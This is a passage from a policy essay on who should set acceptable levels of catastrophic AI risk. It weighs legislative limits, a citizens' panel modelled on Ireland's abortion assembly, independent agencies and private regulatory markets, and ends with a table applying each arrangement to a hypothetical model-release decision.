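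The record doesn't show that precision was the main obstacle, though. The American government objected to global governance in general before anyone had put an exact rule to a vote. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. That limit is fairly precise, but it was easy to accept because neither government wanted to give up that control.

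A legislature can respond to the objection by writing the exact limit before it creates an agency to enforce it. If the main parties still support the limit once they see the exact wording, an independent agency can enforce it without taking sides in the wider dispute. Otherwise, the legislature has learned that the parties agreed only on the phrase.

### A citizens' panel proposes the level

Legislators who are reluctant to name a number might find it easier to vote on one that ordinary citizens have proposed. Ireland did something like this with abortion, which had divided its voters for decades. The constitution had protected "the right to life of the unborn" since 1983, and politicians were wary of reopening the subject.

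In 2016 the Irish parliament set up a Citizens' Assembly of 99 randomly selected members, chaired by a judge. A polling company recruited the members to match the population by age, sex, social class and region. Over five weekends they heard from doctors, lawyers, philosophers and campaigners on both sides, discussed the evidence in small groups and then voted by secret ballot.

Eighty-seven percent of members voted against keeping the constitutional ban on abortion as it was. On a later ballot, 64 percent favored allowing abortion without restriction as to reasons, and 36 percent opposed allowing it on this basis at all. Among those in favor, 48 percent chose a limit of 12 weeks of pregnancy, 44 percent chose 22 weeks, and 8 percent wanted no limit. The 12-week limit therefore had the support of about 31 percent of all members who voted on this question, and the 22-week limit about 28 percent.

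Even after five weekends, the panel mostly agreed on direction but not on level. Its votes were still useful for choosing a level. With members ranked from strictest to most permissive, the median member favored 12 weeks. A parliamentary committee recommended that limit, and the government published a plan for a law based on it. In May 2018, 66 percent of voters approved the constitutional change, and parliament passed the 12-week law in December.

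A panel on catastrophic AI risk could vote on limits in a similar way, and the legislature would then adopt, change or reject the result. This would give the limits a democratic origin, which limits from an agency or an economic model lack.

Critics can object that a hundred people chosen by lot are not accountable to anyone and may not represent the country. If the public were evenly split over a limit, more than a third of random 100-member panels would have at least 55 members on one side by chance. Organizers could also bias the result through their choice of speakers. And a panel's members may come to agree because of what they have learned, while the public, which did not attend, stays divided.

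The risk of a result due to chance is the easiest of these problems to reduce. A legislature could require a majority of at least 70 panel members, because if the public were evenly split, the chance of that many ending up on the same side would be below 1 in 10,000. It could also convene a second panel with different speakers and compare the results. The legislature would still make the decision and be accountable for it.

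The gap between the panel's view and the public's is harder to close. Ireland closed it with a referendum after months of national debate. If a legislature simply adopted a panel's number, officials would have a level to apply, but the legislature would not yet know whether the public accepted it. It could still delegate to an executive agency, which politicians can redirect. By Tucker's standard, delegating to an independent agency would have to wait until the public still accepted the number after some years of argument, and probably a change of government.

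### Delegating because companies already decide

The most direct challenge to Tucker's requirement starts from the fact that when the legislature sets no limit, the company that releases a model chooses one for everybody.

An independent agency seems better placed to make that choice, for the reasons Koessler and colleagues give for preferring regulators to companies. On this argument, a legislature should delegate the choice even if the public will not agree on a level, because otherwise it is left to people with even less authority to make it.

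This is a good argument against making governments wait for public agreement before they act, but Tucker does not think they should wait. He requires public agreement only for insulating an agency from politics. A legislature with enough votes to create an independent agency can usually create an executive agency with the same powers instead, and voters could then change the agency's direction by changing the government. The comparison with companies shows that leaving the level to them is also illegitimate, but that does not make an independent agency legitimate.

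A defender of delegation could answer that the alternatives are not always politically possible. As Moe's theory suggests, a party that expects to lose the next election may vote for a regulator only if the other side cannot take it over. An independent agency may then be the only kind that can pass. The harm from waiting can also be permanent. An agency's decision to delay a model can be reversed by a later legislature, but once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can recall all the copies. (Delay can do permanent harm too, if people die of diseases that the model would have helped to cure.)

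In that situation the argument does weaken the requirement, because insisting on public agreement would leave companies in control indefinitely. A legislature could limit the harm from delegating without agreement by having the agency's powers expire after, for example, five years. Opponents could then try again to change the level without needing the votes to repeal the law. The agency's promises would become less credible as the expiry date approached, but that seems acceptable if it lets the legislature act without public agreement.

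### Regulatory markets

Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Clark, who works at Anthropic, propose a different replacement for company discretion. They argue that governments currently lack the technical skill to write detailed AI rules, and that the companies and standards bodies with that skill lack the democratic authority to make choices about values.

In their model, the government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It then licenses several private regulators, and every company must hire one of them. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency, but all have to achieve the required outcome. The government audits them and can withdraw the license of any that fails. This could attract private investment in testing AI. It would also let countries keep different standards, since each could license only the regulators that met its own.

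Hadfield and Clark's proposal assumes that the government has already chosen the outcome, which is the disputed part of catastrophic risk. In their example, a private tester would need to show that its methods justify "high confidence" that attackers could not use a model to help make a biological weapon. An expert group would decide what "high confidence" means. One member might require a 95 percent chance that the model was safe and another 99.9 percent, which would allow one-fiftieth of the risk. The experts would therefore choose how much danger the public bears, and the market would help companies meet that standard cheaply.

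The paper acknowledges other risks. If only two or three companies build the most advanced models, there may be too few customers to support competing regulators. A private regulator might also go easy on the companies that pay it. The paper cites as examples the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the weak federal oversight of Boeing before two 737 MAX airliners crashed. Regulatory markets are a way to carry out a decision about acceptable risk, which the public or its representatives would still have to make.

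### One release decision under each answer

Suppose a company wants to release a model that would help hospitals find new treatments. An agency's experts estimate that releasing it with the current safeguards would raise the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people. Their best estimate of the increase is 1 in 10,000, but it could plausibly be as low as 1 in 50,000 or as high as 1 in 2,000. Six more months of work would cut all three figures by 80 percent. The limits in the table are invented.

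| Arrangement | What the agency could decide | What it could not decide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The legislature sets a limit of 1 in 5,000, judged by the best estimate | How large the risk is | Whether the limit is right, or whether the treatments justify more risk | The agency must allow the release |
| Experts advise and a minister decides | What to tell the minister and the public about the risk | Whether the company may release the model | The minister chooses |
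| An independent agency enforces an outer limit of 1 in 100 | Whether the risk is above the outer limit | Whether any smaller risk is acceptable | The agency cannot block the release, but politicians can |
| A citizens' panel proposes 1 in 20,000, judged by the best estimate, and the legislature adopts it | How large the risk is | Whether the limit is right | The agency blocks the release until the safeguards improve |
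| An independent agency has an open mandate | How large the risk is, how much is acceptable, and whether the treatments are worth it | Only what the law expressly forbids | The agency chooses |

A private regulator could do the testing under any arrangement in which somebody else has set the limit.

The first result depends on which estimate the law requires the agency to use. The agency would have to block the model if it had to use the highest plausible estimate, 1 in 2,000. If the law did not specify an estimate, the agency could reach either result.

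The outer limit leaves the largest gap in what the agency can decide. This model's risk is at most a twentieth of the limit, so the agency has nothing to enforce. Elected politicians can then decide whether to wait six months for better safeguards, but only if the law also gives a minister the power to stop a release; otherwise the decision stays with the company.
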